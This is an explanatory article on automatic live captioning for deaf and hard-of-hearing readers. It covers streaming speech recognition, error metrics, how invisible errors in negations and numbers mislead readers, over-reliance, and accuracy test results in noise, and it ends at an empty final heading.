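# Automatic live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people: errors, delay and over-reliance

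## How live automatic captions work and who depends on them

Live captions show speech as text while people are still talking. Trained humans produced the live captions on US television until the mid-2010s (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026, *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*). Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, has since taken over a growing share of that work. It has also brought captions to places that rarely had them, such as ordinary video meetings. Deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people depend on captions most. The term covers any degree of hearing loss and includes people who mainly sign, speak, read or combine these. Automatic captions get some words wrong, omit others and lag slightly behind the speaker. Many DHH readers can't check a doubtful caption against the sound, as hearing viewers usually can.

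### From microphone to screen

A live captioning system has to start producing text before the speaker finishes a sentence. The software cuts the audio into short chunks, from well under a second to about three seconds long in recent designs, and a neural network turns each chunk into a numerical description of its sounds. A second component, the decoder, computes which words best fit those sounds and the words that came before. In some of the newest systems, the decoder is a large language model. For the system described in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's speech team started from one of the company's text models because its general knowledge helps with ambiguous names and words that sound alike. Because language models produce fluent text, their wrong guesses could plausibly read well too.

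Captions first appear as provisional text, which the software may still change. *Streaming and partial results*, a documentation page for Amazon Web Services' Transcribe service, shows one sentence going through this stage. The left column gives the amount of audio received so far.

| Seconds of audio | Caption text |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | The Amazon. |
| 2.0 | The Amazon is |
| 2.5 | The Amazon is the law. |
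| 3.0 | The Amazon is the largest |
| 3.5 | The Amazon is the largest ray |
| 4.0 | The Amazon is the largest rain for |
| 4.5 | The Amazon is the largest rainforest. |
| 5.0 | The Amazon is the largest rainforest on the |
| 5.5 | The Amazon is the largest rainforest on the planet. |
| 6.0 | (same words, now final) |

"The law" is a reasonable guess at the first part of "the largest". Someone who glanced at the screen at that moment would have read a complete, grammatical but wrong sentence, which disappeared half a second later. The software also revised its punctuation, adding a full stop after "Amazon", "law" and "rainforest" and removing it each time more speech arrived.

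The line becomes final when the speaker pauses or someone else starts talking. Transcribe then marks the segment as complete and gives each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, the software's estimate of how likely the word is to be right. Any mistakes still in the line stay there. In Alibaba's design, a larger model reprocesses the whole utterance once it ends and replaces the provisional line with its own version, so words that have been on screen for the length of a sentence can still change.

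The developer of a captioning product decides how much of this revision readers see. The developer can hold the text back until a segment is complete, which makes it steady but late and in bursts, or show each provisional version as it comes. Amazon Web Services also offers a compromise that locks all but the last few words, which makes the captions somewhat less accurate. It suggests that developers put the unlocked words in italics to warn readers that they may change. In its example of the strictest locking, the finished sentence reads "rain forest" instead of "rainforest".

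Software that transcribes a finished recording avoids most of these difficulties because it can use the words that come after a given word as well as those before it. Jia, Tamm and Van hamme (2026), in *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR*, describe two problems for live systems. A chunk of audio may end in the middle of a word, so the decoder outputs "Iris" when the speaker is saying "Irish". Or the sound may be complete but ambiguous until later words clarify it, as with "write" and "right". The usual remedy is lookahead, which means waiting for a little more audio before choosing a word, but more lookahead delays the caption further.

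According to Alibaba's follow-up, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the live version of the system does not label who is speaking, although the version for finished recordings does. Both generations can also "polish" speech as they transcribe it, dropping fillers and repetitions and keeping only the corrected half of a self-correction. If a speaker says "Tuesday, no, Wednesday", a polished caption may show just "Wednesday", which is easier to read but omits some of what was said.

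### Counting the errors

Engineers sort caption mistakes into three types. In a substitution, the caption has a different word from the one spoken. In a deletion, a spoken word is missing. In an insertion, the caption has a word that nobody said. The standard score, word error rate (WER), adds up the three and divides by the number of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a clinic receptionist says, "The nurse will not call you before nine tomorrow," and the caption reads, "The nurse will call you back before five tomorrow." The caption has one deletion ("not"), one insertion ("back") and one substitution ("five" for "nine"). The receptionist spoke nine words, so the word error rate (WER) is (1 + 1 + 1) / 9, or about 33%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

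The formula gives every word the same weight. If the caption had dropped only "not", the score would have been 11%, the same as if it had dropped only "the". Amazon's harmless "rain forest" would score 22% on its nine-word sentence, because it counts as one substitution and one insertion, unless the scorer standardized the spelling first. WER also leaves out punctuation, speaker names and descriptions of sounds. Researchers have built other scores that try to weigh errors by their effect on meaning, but WER requires only a correct transcript for comparison, and it remains the standard measure.

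Jia and colleagues also measured how much accuracy drops when a recognizer works live, using a small set of recordings of people reading books aloud. With each whole recording available, WER was 5.5%. Working live in chunks of about three-quarters of a second, with no lookahead, the recognizer had a WER of 9.0%. Waiting for one further chunk lowered this to 7.3%, and waiting for a second lowered it only to 7.0%. The gap between live and whole-recording transcription is more informative than the absolute error rates, because the recognizer was a research model with little training data. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* gives an error rate of 1.19% on the full collection from which the small set came.

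A small added delay can make captions noticeably more accurate. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) describes another recent live recognizer, whose developers lengthened the lookahead in two steps that each added about 0.27 seconds of expected delay. Each step cut the average error rate over five test sets by roughly 1.25 percentage points. A score that also penalizes words credited to the wrong speaker improved by more, 1.8 points and then 2.5. Jia and colleagues tried to gain accuracy with less delay by making the system wait only on doubtful words. This matched the accuracy of waiting a full chunk every time (a 6.5% error rate on the larger test set), while the typical word appeared after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.9. These figures exclude computing time.

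### Human captioners

Three human methods came before automatic captions and still compete with them. A stenographer presses combinations of keys on a machine called a stenotype to write a syllable or whole word at a time, and software converts this phonetic shorthand into ordinary text. A respeaker listens to the program and repeats it into speech recognition software, which then has to recognize only one trained voice instead of everyone in the studio. Newsrooms also feed the presenter's script directly into the captions, which works only while the presenter follows it.

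Communication access realtime translation (CART) refers more to a service than to a technique. A trained person captions live for a particular person or event, such as a lecture or a doctor's appointment, often remotely. On captioned telephone calls, the person who produces or corrects the text is called a communications assistant.

Automatic captions are faster than human ones, because a human has to hear and understand the words before entering them. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen (2025), in *Fit for What Purpose?*, put the typical delay of automatic captions at 2 to 3 seconds, compared with averages of 4 to 7 seconds for human captions in the UK and US and 10 seconds in Spain. The delay on American television may be longer. Thompson and colleagues found that captions they recorded from live broadcasts in the Washington area typically ran 7 to 12 seconds late, though they could not be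 sure which method had produced the captions.

Human captioners also leave out more than the software does. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen cite reductions of 6–7% of the speech in the US, 15% in the UK and as much as 33% in Spain, compared with only 0.07% for automatic captions. Captioners cut some words deliberately, to remove hesitations and give viewers time to look at the picture, and miss others because they cannot keep up. In *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, Romero-Fresco and Fresno (2023) found that automatic captions from 2018 had mostly lost words through glitches and mishearings, as when "there is the fence now" became "Darius defense now".

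Human live captioners can judge which mistakes matter, and they normally have instructions to go back and fix errors that distort the meaning. Automatic captions also change, as the Amazon sentence did, but only because more audio has made other words more probable, and nobody checks whether the result makes sense to the reader.

Two undated price lists on a Minnesota state website show what human captioning can cost. The Viscardi Center charges $136 an hour for remote CART and $526.50 for an in-person captioner, with a three-hour minimum. Access Resource charges $125 an hour for remote captioning on weekdays and $135 outside business hours, with a one-hour minimum. At those rates, captioning a ten-minute conversation costs at least $125, and someone has to arrange the captioning beforehand.

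The supply of human captioners is also limited. In *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) counts about 17,700 jobs in the two occupations combined in 2024 and expects no growth by 2034. Half of those jobs are in state and local government outside schools and hospitals, and most court reporters work in courts or legislatures, so the number of people available to caption a class or a medical visit must be much smaller. Training programs usually take two or three years.

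Automatic captioning has none of these limits, and the industry has adopted it quickly. AI-Media, one of the largest captioning companies, made most of its live captions by respeaking until 2023. By early 2025, software with no human involvement produced an estimated 80% of them, according to Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen. They also trace the spread of automatic captions in Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet to the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps can also caption calls. Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *From Captions to Context* (2026) profiles one, Rylo (formerly Nagish), which the US telecommunications regulator has certified for captioned calls.

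Caption glasses show the text on the lens so that the wearer can keep looking at the speaker, and they are now an ordinary consumer product. The Hearing Review's *RayNeo Launches AI Smart Glasses With Real-Time Captioning and Live Translation* (2026) announces a pair with four microphones, and Yale Alumni Magazine's *Reading the room* describes another pair that a student developed for hard-of-hearing people. Neither article tests how well the glasses work.

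### Who reads captions, and who can check them

Thompson and colleagues surveyed 216 regular caption users across the United States and found a varied group. About 58% described themselves as deaf, others were hard of hearing or late-deafened, and 13% were hearing. Some 72% used American Sign Language (ASL) and 49% used spoken English; many used both. While 57% had the sound on at least some of the time, the rest relied on the text. The team recruited through community organizations and personal networks, and more than three-quarters of the participants had a university degree, so these percentages are not estimates for all caption users.

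Written English is a second language for many signers, so some caption readers have had less practice in it than others. That doesn't imply weak English. Half of the study's authors, nearly all of whom are DHH, also have written English as a second language, and 87% of the participants rated their English as high. The participants were highly educated, though, so the sample probably understates how many caption readers have had less practice.

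People also get information from lipreading, though some get more than others. Schneider, Stöver and Weissgerber (2026), in *Impact of visual mouth image presentation on speech perception in noise*, tested 12 people with cochlear implants and 13 with normal hearing, and found that video of a real speaker improved understanding of speech in noise. In *Multisensory assessment for hearing phenotypes*, hearing-aid users gained more from combining sound with the sight of a speaker's face than cochlear-implant users did, possibly because the implant users were already relying heavily on what they saw. Captions complicate lipreading because a person reading them is not looking at the speaker's mouth.

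These differences affect who can catch an error. The caption in which the nurse will "call you back before five tomorrow" contains an invisible error, one that changes the meaning but still reads sensibly. "Darius defense now" is a visible error, and most readers would at least stop at it. A hard-of-hearing patient with some usable sound might catch the stress on "not". A lipreader might notice that the receptionist's teeth never touched her lip for the "f" in "five". Either of them would have to remember that cue for the two or three seconds before the caption arrived. A deaf patient reading the screen without sound would have no reason to doubt the caption. Someone reading in a second language may not always be able to tell a visible error from an unfamiliar English phrase.

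The disadvantages also tend to overlap, since a reader who cannot check a caption by ear is more likely than average to be reading it in a second language. In the survey by Thompson and colleagues, participants who identified as Deaf were less likely to use audio and less likely to name English as a primary language. The correlations with hearing status were moderate, 0.62 for audio use and 0.47 for English, so there are many exceptions.

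Automatic captions are still worth having despite these problems. A late-deafened contributor to The JCR, a journal for court reporters, describes relying on CART, live captioning by a person, because English is their first language and they do not sign fluently. The contributor says event organizers often book an ASL interpreter by default and have never heard of CART, and that when no captioner is available, they are left out of the conversation. A court reporters' journal has an interest in promoting CART, but the account is plausible. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, who consider human captioning the better service, accept that software now provides captions in settings that had none, at a price no human can match. People don't book a captioner to ask a question at a pharmacy counter or chat after a meeting. For a person who can't hear those conversations, automatic captions are often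 the only captions available, even if they contain mistakes.

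## How a wrong, late or missing word misleads a reader

This section analyzes how captions mislead people, using definitions, errors that researchers have found in real captions, and invented examples. These can't show how often captions mislead people in daily life.

### Errors that show and errors that don't

WER treats all errors alike, so people who test captions have tried sorting errors by their likely effect on a reader. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) describes one such scheme, VIME, which stands for visible, invisible, minor and essential errors. The report comes from a working group of deaf and hard-of-hearing advocates, captioning companies and academics that advised the US telecommunications regulator on captioned phone calls. The examples below come from an imaginary call to a pharmacy.

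| Category | What it means | Words spoken | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Broken grammar or an odd change of meaning draws attention to the caption | "Your prescription is ready." | "Your prescription is red tea." |
| Invisible | The meaning changes, but the sentence is complete and suits the conversation | "See the doctor before you stop the tablets." | "See the doctor before you start the tablets." |
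| Minor | One isolated wrong word neither changes the meaning nor confuses | "Bring the card with you." | "Bring your card with you." |
| Essential | A detail is wrong but has the right form | "Take fifteen milligrams." | "Take fifty milligrams." |

Essential errors typically affect times, dates, addresses, phone numbers, sums of money, measurements and names. They are by definition invisible, meaning that the reader can't spot them in the captions, so "fifth teen" for "fifteen" would not count as one.

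The clinic caption in which the nurse "will call you back before five tomorrow" contains three of the four types of error. Omitting "not" is an invisible error, replacing "nine" with "five" is an essential error, and adding "back" is a minor error.

MITRE warns that VIME relies on judgment, so two assessors may score the same caption differently. Assessors have the correct transcript and must also guess what someone without it would notice, which depends on the reader. A patient who has taken fifteen milligrams for years would immediately spot "fifty" in the captions as an error, but a patient with a new prescription would not.

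### Losing "am" and losing "not"

MITRE illustrates the weakness of word error rate (WER) with the sentence "I am not allergic to penicillin". It has six words, so a caption that drops any one of them has a WER of 1/6, or about 17%. If the caption drops "am", the result is clumsy but clear ("I not allergic to penicillin"), but if it drops "not", the result is the opposite of what the speaker said ("I am allergic to penicillin"). A reader would be more likely to complain about the missing "am", because the caption without "not" is grammatical and shows no sign of an error.

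The harm caused by a missing "not" depends on the sentence. Here, a deaf doctor reading the wrong caption would probably avoid a safe drug and prescribe another antibiotic, perhaps a less suitable one. Dropping "not" from "You must not take penicillin" could endanger a patient.

According to MITRE, averaging over a large set of test calls partly makes up for this flaw. That helps in comparing two captioning systems only if about the same proportion of each system's errors is misleading, which isn't always so. In Romero-Fresco and Fresno's 2018 tests on British television clips, Google's software made about 28 errors a minute and Microsoft's about 21. The researchers used the NER model, in which trained assessors grade each error by its effect on comprehension. A "serious" error introduces a credible but wrong meaning, much like an invisible or essential error in VIME. The assessors graded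 1% of Google's errors as serious and 2% of Microsoft's, or roughly 0.3 a minute for Google and 0.4 for Microsoft. The percentages are rounded, so the real difference could be nil, but Google's larger error count did not mean more misleading captions.

The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning, a professional body for captioners, added a statement to the report opposing word error rate (WER) as the only measure of accuracy, partly because a missing "not" could be catastrophic. Eight members of the group endorsed the statement. The group itself had recommended WER only until a better measure is available.

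### Wrong words, gaps and late lines

Readers usually catch a mistake because a word doesn't fit, but speech recognition software favors words that fit. Human captioners also substitute plausible words. Apone, Brooks and O'Connell (2010), in *Caption Viewer Survey*, asked 352 viewers to rate errors from live US television news, which stenographers mostly captioned at the time. About 65% of viewers thought garbled syllables would greatly affect or completely destroy their understanding, compared with 55% for a real but wrong word and 38% for a word that sounded the same as the right one. For most of the examples, though, viewers saw the correct words next to the caption, which they wouldn't at home. The ratings therefore measure how bad an error seems to someone who already knows about it.

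Errors that viewers notice also do harm. Apone and colleagues describe viewers trying to make sense of nonsensical captions, failing, and missing the captions that follow while they try.

Some errors may also go unnoticed. In their survey, only 7% of deaf viewers said that live news captions had many significant errors, compared with 14% of hard-of-hearing viewers, 17% of late-deafened viewers and 18% of hearing viewers. The researchers suggest that people with some hearing may get clues to what the captions missed, or that deaf viewers may have become better at working out the meaning of faulty text. If the second explanation is right, deaf viewers are less vulnerable than they seem. The survey doesn't show which is right, and it included only 42 late-deafened and 34 hearing people.

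Negations and numbers are especially risky. Romero-Fresco and Fresno found that automatic captions often got short words wrong, such as "go" for "ago" and "is" for "he's". Many English negatives are marked only by a faint "n't", so "can" and "can't" may sound nearly the same on a poor line. The rest of the sentence rarely shows that a number is wrong, because an appointment, for example, could be at almost any hour. Error counts also understate the problem. Under the scoring rules in MITRE's report, a phone number with two wrong digits counts as one error, the same as "a" for "the".

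Readers may not be able to tell that words are missing. Suppose a nurse says, "You can drive home afterwards. Unless you have the sedative." If the software drops the second sentence, the caption still looks complete and grammatical, but it could lead a sedated patient to drive. A blank screen is also ambiguous, because either nobody is talking or the captions have failed. MITRE lists a "silence indicator" among the features that could help callers tell the difference. Face to face, a deaf person could notice the failure by seeing the speaker's lips move, but they can't do this on an ordinary phone call. Captioning software can also hallucinate words when nobody has spoken, and a reader who can't hear the audio has no particular reason to doubt them.

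Captions can also mislead when every word is right. If someone in a meeting asks whether to cancel an order, and the manager says "No" and a trainee says "Yes", a reader without speaker labels can't tell what the manager decided. When Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen tested AI-Media's captioning software, counting wrong speaker labels added 50% to 100% to the number of errors in some videos with a lot of interaction. They graded most of these errors as minor but acknowledged that they could have graded many as more serious.

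Punctuation errors can have a similar effect. One person in their recordings said it was fun "to talk to her. In school, I hated it". The caption read "to talk to her in school. I hated it". The WER for those words is zero, but the caption attaches "in school" to what was fun instead of what the speaker hated.

Late captions cause trouble because people take turns speaking. MITRE notes that pauses between turns follow cultural norms and that a caption may arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a nurse on the phone asks, "Any allergies?", waits two seconds and moves on to "Any chest pain?" The patient, who has just read the question about allergies, answers "No", and the nurse takes this as the answer about chest pain. The patient's record may now be wrong even though both captions were correct. A correction can also come too late. In MITRE's proposed delay test, timing stops when the first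 version of a word appears, even if it is wrong. If the speaker says "apples" and the caption first shows "oranges", the measured delay is the time to "oranges", and testers would record the wait for the correction separately.

As MITRE also points out, people on a phone call can clear up misunderstandings, which television viewers can't do. But one of the callers has to notice the misunderstanding first. If a patient answers, "So I'll start the tablets after I've seen the doctor," the pharmacist can hear the mistake and correct it, but if the patient only says "OK, thanks," the pharmacist can't tell that anything is wrong.

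### Over-reliance and dependence

Over-reliance means acting on a wrong or incomplete caption because one believes it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance on AI in general as a behavior, distinct from trust. Trust affects what people do, but so do other factors, such as saving time. A person can doubt a caption and still act on it because their bus is leaving.

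The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting a caption that is right. A patient who has seen captions get times wrong might ignore a correctly captioned notice that the clinic has moved an appointment, and turn up at the old time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that covers both mistakes: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Telling people to distrust all captions would therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

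Over-reliance on captions is awkward to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a method in which a person makes a decision alone and then sees the AI's advice. The person has over-relied on the AI if their first decision was right and they switched because of wrong advice. This method could work for a hard-of-hearing listener who hears "fifteen", reads "fifty" and believes the caption, but not for a deaf reader who hears no sound and so has no first answer to change.

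That reader depends on the captions, which means they have no other way to get the words. Dependence is not a mistake, and caution does not remove it. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" differently, to mean the habit of letting AI do things that people could do themselves.

Even a dependent reader can often choose between acting on a caption and checking it, by asking the speaker to repeat something, reading a number back or requesting it in writing. Let *p* be the chance that a normal-looking caption is misleading, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is, and *c* the cost of checking. Assuming the check works, it is worthwhile when

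*p* × *L* > *c*

*L* is close to zero in small talk but may be very large when the caption gives a dose of medicine. The burden of checking matters too, because asking someone to repeat themselves takes time, interrupts the conversation and gets harder after several requests. A reader who weighs all this sensibly will still sometimes act on a wrong caption. That fits the definition of over-reliance, but it doesn't mean the reader was careless.

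### How many errors pass unnoticed

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. It rests on four assumptions, chosen for illustration:

- The talk lasts ten minutes at 150 words a minute, which makes 1,500 words.
- WER is 10%, which makes 150 errors.
- Invisible errors, including essential ones, make up 2% of all errors.
- The reader has no sound, notices every visible error and misses every invisible one.

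The number of misleading errors that pass unnoticed is then 1,500 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 3, or one every three minutes and twenty seconds. The other 147 errors are harmless or obvious. The next table varies the two least certain assumptions. Its highest error rate, 17.2%, is the average Thompson and colleagues found for automatic captions on 70 clips of live American television.

| Invisible share of errors | WER 5% | WER 10% | WER 17.2% |
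|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 5% | 3.8 | 7.5 | 12.9 |

The share of invisible errors is the least certain of these numbers. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen graded 0.8% of the errors in AI-Media's English captions as serious, and 1.1% in Spanish. But 65% of the English errors were in punctuation, which WER doesn't count. If none of those was serious, serious errors would make up 0.8 / 0.35, or about 2.3%, of the rest. The figure is probably a little lower, since they say that punctuation errors can occasionally be serious.

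Earlier counts are similar. Romero-Fresco and Fresno reported error rates for automatic captions in 2018, 2020 and 2021. Multiplying those rates by the shares of errors that were serious gives roughly two to six serious errors per ten minutes. The match is partly coincidence, because those captions also had many punctuation errors and came from older software.

If three misleading errors in 1,500 words fell in different sentences, they would affect about one ten-word sentence in fifty. At that rate *p* is about 0.02, so a caption is worth checking when a mistake would do more than fifty times as much harm as the trouble of asking. A mistake in most remarks would do far less harm than that, but a mistake about a dose or the time of a flight could easily do more. It is reasonable to believe most captions and check a few details, provided the reader can tell which details matter.

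### Could more accurate captions mislead more people?

Improving captions might not make them less misleading. People reading without sound judge captions largely by the errors they can see. As those become rare, readers may stop checking, and the remaining errors they can't spot could then do more harm.

The number of times a reader is misled equals the number of invisible errors multiplied by the share of them the reader acts on without checking. Suppose better software halves the invisible errors in ten minutes from 3 to 1.5. A reader whose share rises from 30% to 70% is then misled 1.05 times instead of 0.9, slightly more often than before. A reader who starts at 60% is misled 1.8 times before the improvement and at most 1.5 times after it, even if they stop checking entirely. Halving the errors can therefore leave readers misled more often only if they currently check more than half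 of those errors.

That probably excludes many of the most dependent readers, who can't keep stopping a conversation to ask. They would benefit from almost any reduction in invisible errors. The argument is more worrying for a hard-of-hearing person who now checks the caption against what they hear and might stop checking.

Better accuracy might also remove visible errors faster than invisible ones. Romero-Fresco and Fresno's counts give mixed evidence. In their 2020 comparison, stenographers made 307 errors and automatic captions contained 1,295 over the same amount of video. About a dozen errors in each set were serious, which was 4% of the stenographers' errors and 1% of the software's. In 2021, the human captions had 89 errors, of which about 2 (2%) were serious, and the automatic captions had 606, of which about 18 (3%) were serious.

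Those figures compare people with software, but the argument is about software getting better. For automatic captions alone, the share of errors that were serious was 1% to 3% in the 2018–2021 tests and about 1% in the newer tests by Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen. The recordings and software differed, but these results don't suggest that the errors left in better captions are more misleading. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen suggest that errors are becoming less serious, but they compare their results with a British study of human captions, where the share was 5%.

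Research on other kinds of automation doesn't settle how trust would change. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence that people monitoring a machine notice fewer of its failures when it is highly reliable, which supports the argument. But *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation. In the experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust depended on the automation's initial reliability and did not follow later changes. If trust in captions works the same way, the reader most at risk may be someone who first uses them in a quiet room and then in a noisy clinic.

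Viewers' ratings of their own understanding can't show whether captions misled them. A patient who reads the wrong dose, "fifty milligrams", and believes it will report having understood perfectly. Thompson and colleagues asked viewers how much they had understood, and caution that this is different from testing comprehension with a quiz.

A proper test would give the same people captions of different accuracy over several weeks, long enough for their habits to change. Researchers would need to know where every invisible error was, probably by planting errors in simulated appointments and calls, since doing so in real ones could hurt someone. They would record whether each person acted on the caption, checked it or rejected it, and would do the same for correct captions to detect under-reliance. Checking would have to take time or interrupt the conversation, or people would check far more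 than they do in real life. Researchers would also need to separate the results by how much of the sound each person can use. If people acted on more misleading captions per hour with the accurate software than with the poor software, the argument would be right.

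## Accuracy measured on recorded speech

Most published accuracy figures for speech recognition come from recordings. Researchers choose some audio, have people transcribe it, play it into each system and count the differences between the system's transcript and the human one. Every system gets the same speech, so these tests are good for comparing products, but the scores depend heavily on which recordings the researchers pick and what they count as an error.

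### Eleven services on university lectures

Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024) wanted to check claims of near-perfect accuracy against the complaints of deaf and hard-of-hearing users. On June 22, 2023, they ran 11 speech recognition services on 120 clips, each about three minutes long, and reported the results in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*. Ninety clips came from lectures and talks on YouTube, split evenly among native English speakers, people speaking English as a second language, and German speakers. The other 30 came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that developers often use for training and testing.

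The team deliberately chose fairly easy clips, each with a single presenter, decent sound and no strong accent. They left out videos that already had human-made captions, since developers might have trained their software on them. Two people then hand-corrected a draft transcript of each clip produced by Whisper, a free OpenAI model that was also in the test. Any mistakes they missed would therefore have slightly favored Whisper.

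The table gives the average WER for seven of the services when they had the whole recording to work with.

| Service | Native English | English as a second language |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper (large-v2) | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Speechmatics | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Microsoft | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Amazon | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| Deepgram | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| IBM | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Google | 20.1% | 28.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 7.0% | 10.2% |

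The worst service made about seven times as many errors as the best on the same native English lectures. Error rates on individual English clips ranged from 0% to 53.8%. Seven different services came first on at least one clip, so no single service was always best. German was harder, with an average error rate of 15.3%.

Eight of the services could also transcribe live. Their average WER on the English clips rose from 9.4% when they had the whole recording to 10.9% live, or about 16% more errors. The team sent the audio faster than real time, so the gap may be different in actual use. Whisper had no live mode in this test, so the lowest error rates in the table weren't available for live captions.

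The large companies mostly published no error rates that Kuhn and colleagues could check, promising "high-quality transcription" or "state-of-the-art accuracy" instead. Some smaller companies did publish figures. In five of the earlier tests that the researchers collected, a company compared its own product with rivals, and its own did best every time. SpeechText.AI, for example, reported an error rate of about 4% for its own product and about 14% for Microsoft's. On the native English lectures, however, its error rate was 8.4%, nearly twice Microsoft's 4.4%. The company may have got its own figures without cheating, because a recognizer does best on speech that resembles its training data, and a company may well test on similar speech.

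Scoring rules affect the measured error rate about as much as the choice of recordings does. When Kuhn and colleagues counted every difference in capitals, punctuation and spelling, the average error rate over all the clips was 21.8%. Ignoring capitals and punctuation in the same transcripts cut it to 11.3%, and treating pairs such as "isn't" and "is not" as the same cut it to 10.2%. Most published scores use lenient rules like these, although the US telecommunications regulator expects captions to have correct punctuation and capitals.

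The researchers also gave the services a list of names and abbreviations from each talk. The average error rate fell only from 8.6% to 8.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. But some names and technical terms appeared in the transcripts only when the service had the list, and students may need those words most.

### Live systems in late 2026

The figures from 2023 are now out of date. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested 11 live systems in October and early November 2026, sending the audio at the speed of speech. They work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recognizer, which was not in the test. They were interested in dictation, but systems that transcribe live speech for dictation can also produce captions.

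All the systems did well on clear, familiar material. When 107 people read the same well-known passage in a soundproofed studio, WER was between 0.8% and 2.5%, though the passage may have been in the systems' training data. A harder test used 73 everyday messages that one team member read in a quiet room while switching between American, South Asian, British and Irish accents. Measured against the words the reader spoke, WER ranged from 3.7% to 9.8%. Differences in how numbers were written, such as "seven" instead of "7", counted as errors.

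Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation. Alibaba's recognizer had an error rate of 1.19% on LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech. On the company's own industrial recordings in English, the rate was 13.4% when it worked live with a delay of 0.4 seconds and 11.8% when it had the whole recording, according to *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*. Working live therefore increased errors by about 14%, close to the 16% that Kuhn and colleagues found three years earlier. The average error rate on American television clips was higher, at 17.2%. Error rates for meeting captions are likely to be closer to these figures than to the scores on read speech.

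Even very accurate systems do worse on some of the words that matter most. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three systems on live calls. The best had a WER of only 1.47%, but its error rate on amounts of money was 2.86%. Systems can also do worse on names. Mansoor and colleagues found that, across all the English messages, Deepgram's system got 81% of names right, compared with 91% of other words. The other systems also did worse on names, but those differences could be due to chance. Because names made up so few of the words, Deepgram's gap added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

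### Noise and quiet voices

The systems differ much more on noisy recordings than on clear speech. In one test, Mansoor and colleagues used 100 audiobook sentences that other researchers had played in a room and recorded with a distant microphone. Some recordings had a television on in the background, and others had several people talking, which engineers call babble. The last column shows results for the 107 studio speakers reading their passage in a whisper.

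| System | Clean recording | Distant microphone, quiet room | With television | With babble | Whispered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 38.7% | 25.0% |
| AssemblyAI 3.6 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 59.6% | 8.1% |
| ElevenLabs | 2.8% | 4.6% | 19.4% | 66.6% | 1.5% |
| Gemini | 2.5% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 81.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-Live | 3.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% | 85.1% | 2.1% |
| Deepgram | 4.3% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 94.9% | 4.0% |

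On clean recordings, these six systems are within about two percentage points of each other. With background babble, the best system, Zoom's, gets more than a third of the words wrong, and the worst gets almost nothing right. Zoom's system also gets nearly a quarter of whispered words wrong, while Gemini, one of the worst with babble, transcribes whispers almost perfectly. Someone who chose a system for its accuracy in a noisy cafeteria could therefore get poor captions when a person whispers to them in a library.

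Most of the errors in babble were missing words, though ElevenLabs had more wrong words (34%) than missing ones (26%). Gemini produced no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. None of the systems transcribed much of the background talk. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, a study of Arabic speech in noise, found that listeners mostly left out words they couldn't identify, while Whisper and TurboScribe, the two automatic systems, more often substituted or inserted plausible wrong words, which caption readers could fail to notice.

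The babble test is also the closest of these measurements to a test of overlapping talk. But its recordings had one main speaker, and the systems were right to ignore everyone else. When two people in a meeting answer a question at once, the reader needs both answers.

Accuracy also depends on how the developer of a captioning product sets up the recognizer. Mansoor and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen model themselves, with a speech detector in front of it to judge when somebody was talking. The system missed 32% of the words in the team's own whispered messages. Making the detector less strict cut that to 6%, without any change to the recognizer.

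Older tests show that noise can make caption apps fail when a hard-of-hearing person most needs them. In *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps for the Hearing Impaired*, Pragt, van Hengel and colleagues (2022) chose four phone apps in 2019 and gave them the tests their Dutch clinic used on patients. With the phone one meter from a loudspeaker in a quiet room, WER was 19–34% for a recorded English conversation and 25–66% for a Dutch recording. The team then played three-digit sequences in noise. Even the best apps needed the speech to be 8 decibels louder than the noise to get half of the sequences right. In an earlier study that the team cites, people with cochlear implants managed with speech that was on average 1.8 decibels quieter than the noise.

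The comparison somewhat favored the patients, who knew they would hear only digits, while the apps tried to turn the digits into sentences. The apps are also out of date. In the newer Arabic study, hearing-impaired listeners who weren't wearing their hearing aids had more difficulty than the software throughout. Captions can therefore be useful in noise to someone who hears little without aids, even if they're less accurate than another person's hearing with an implant.

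### Words that nobody said

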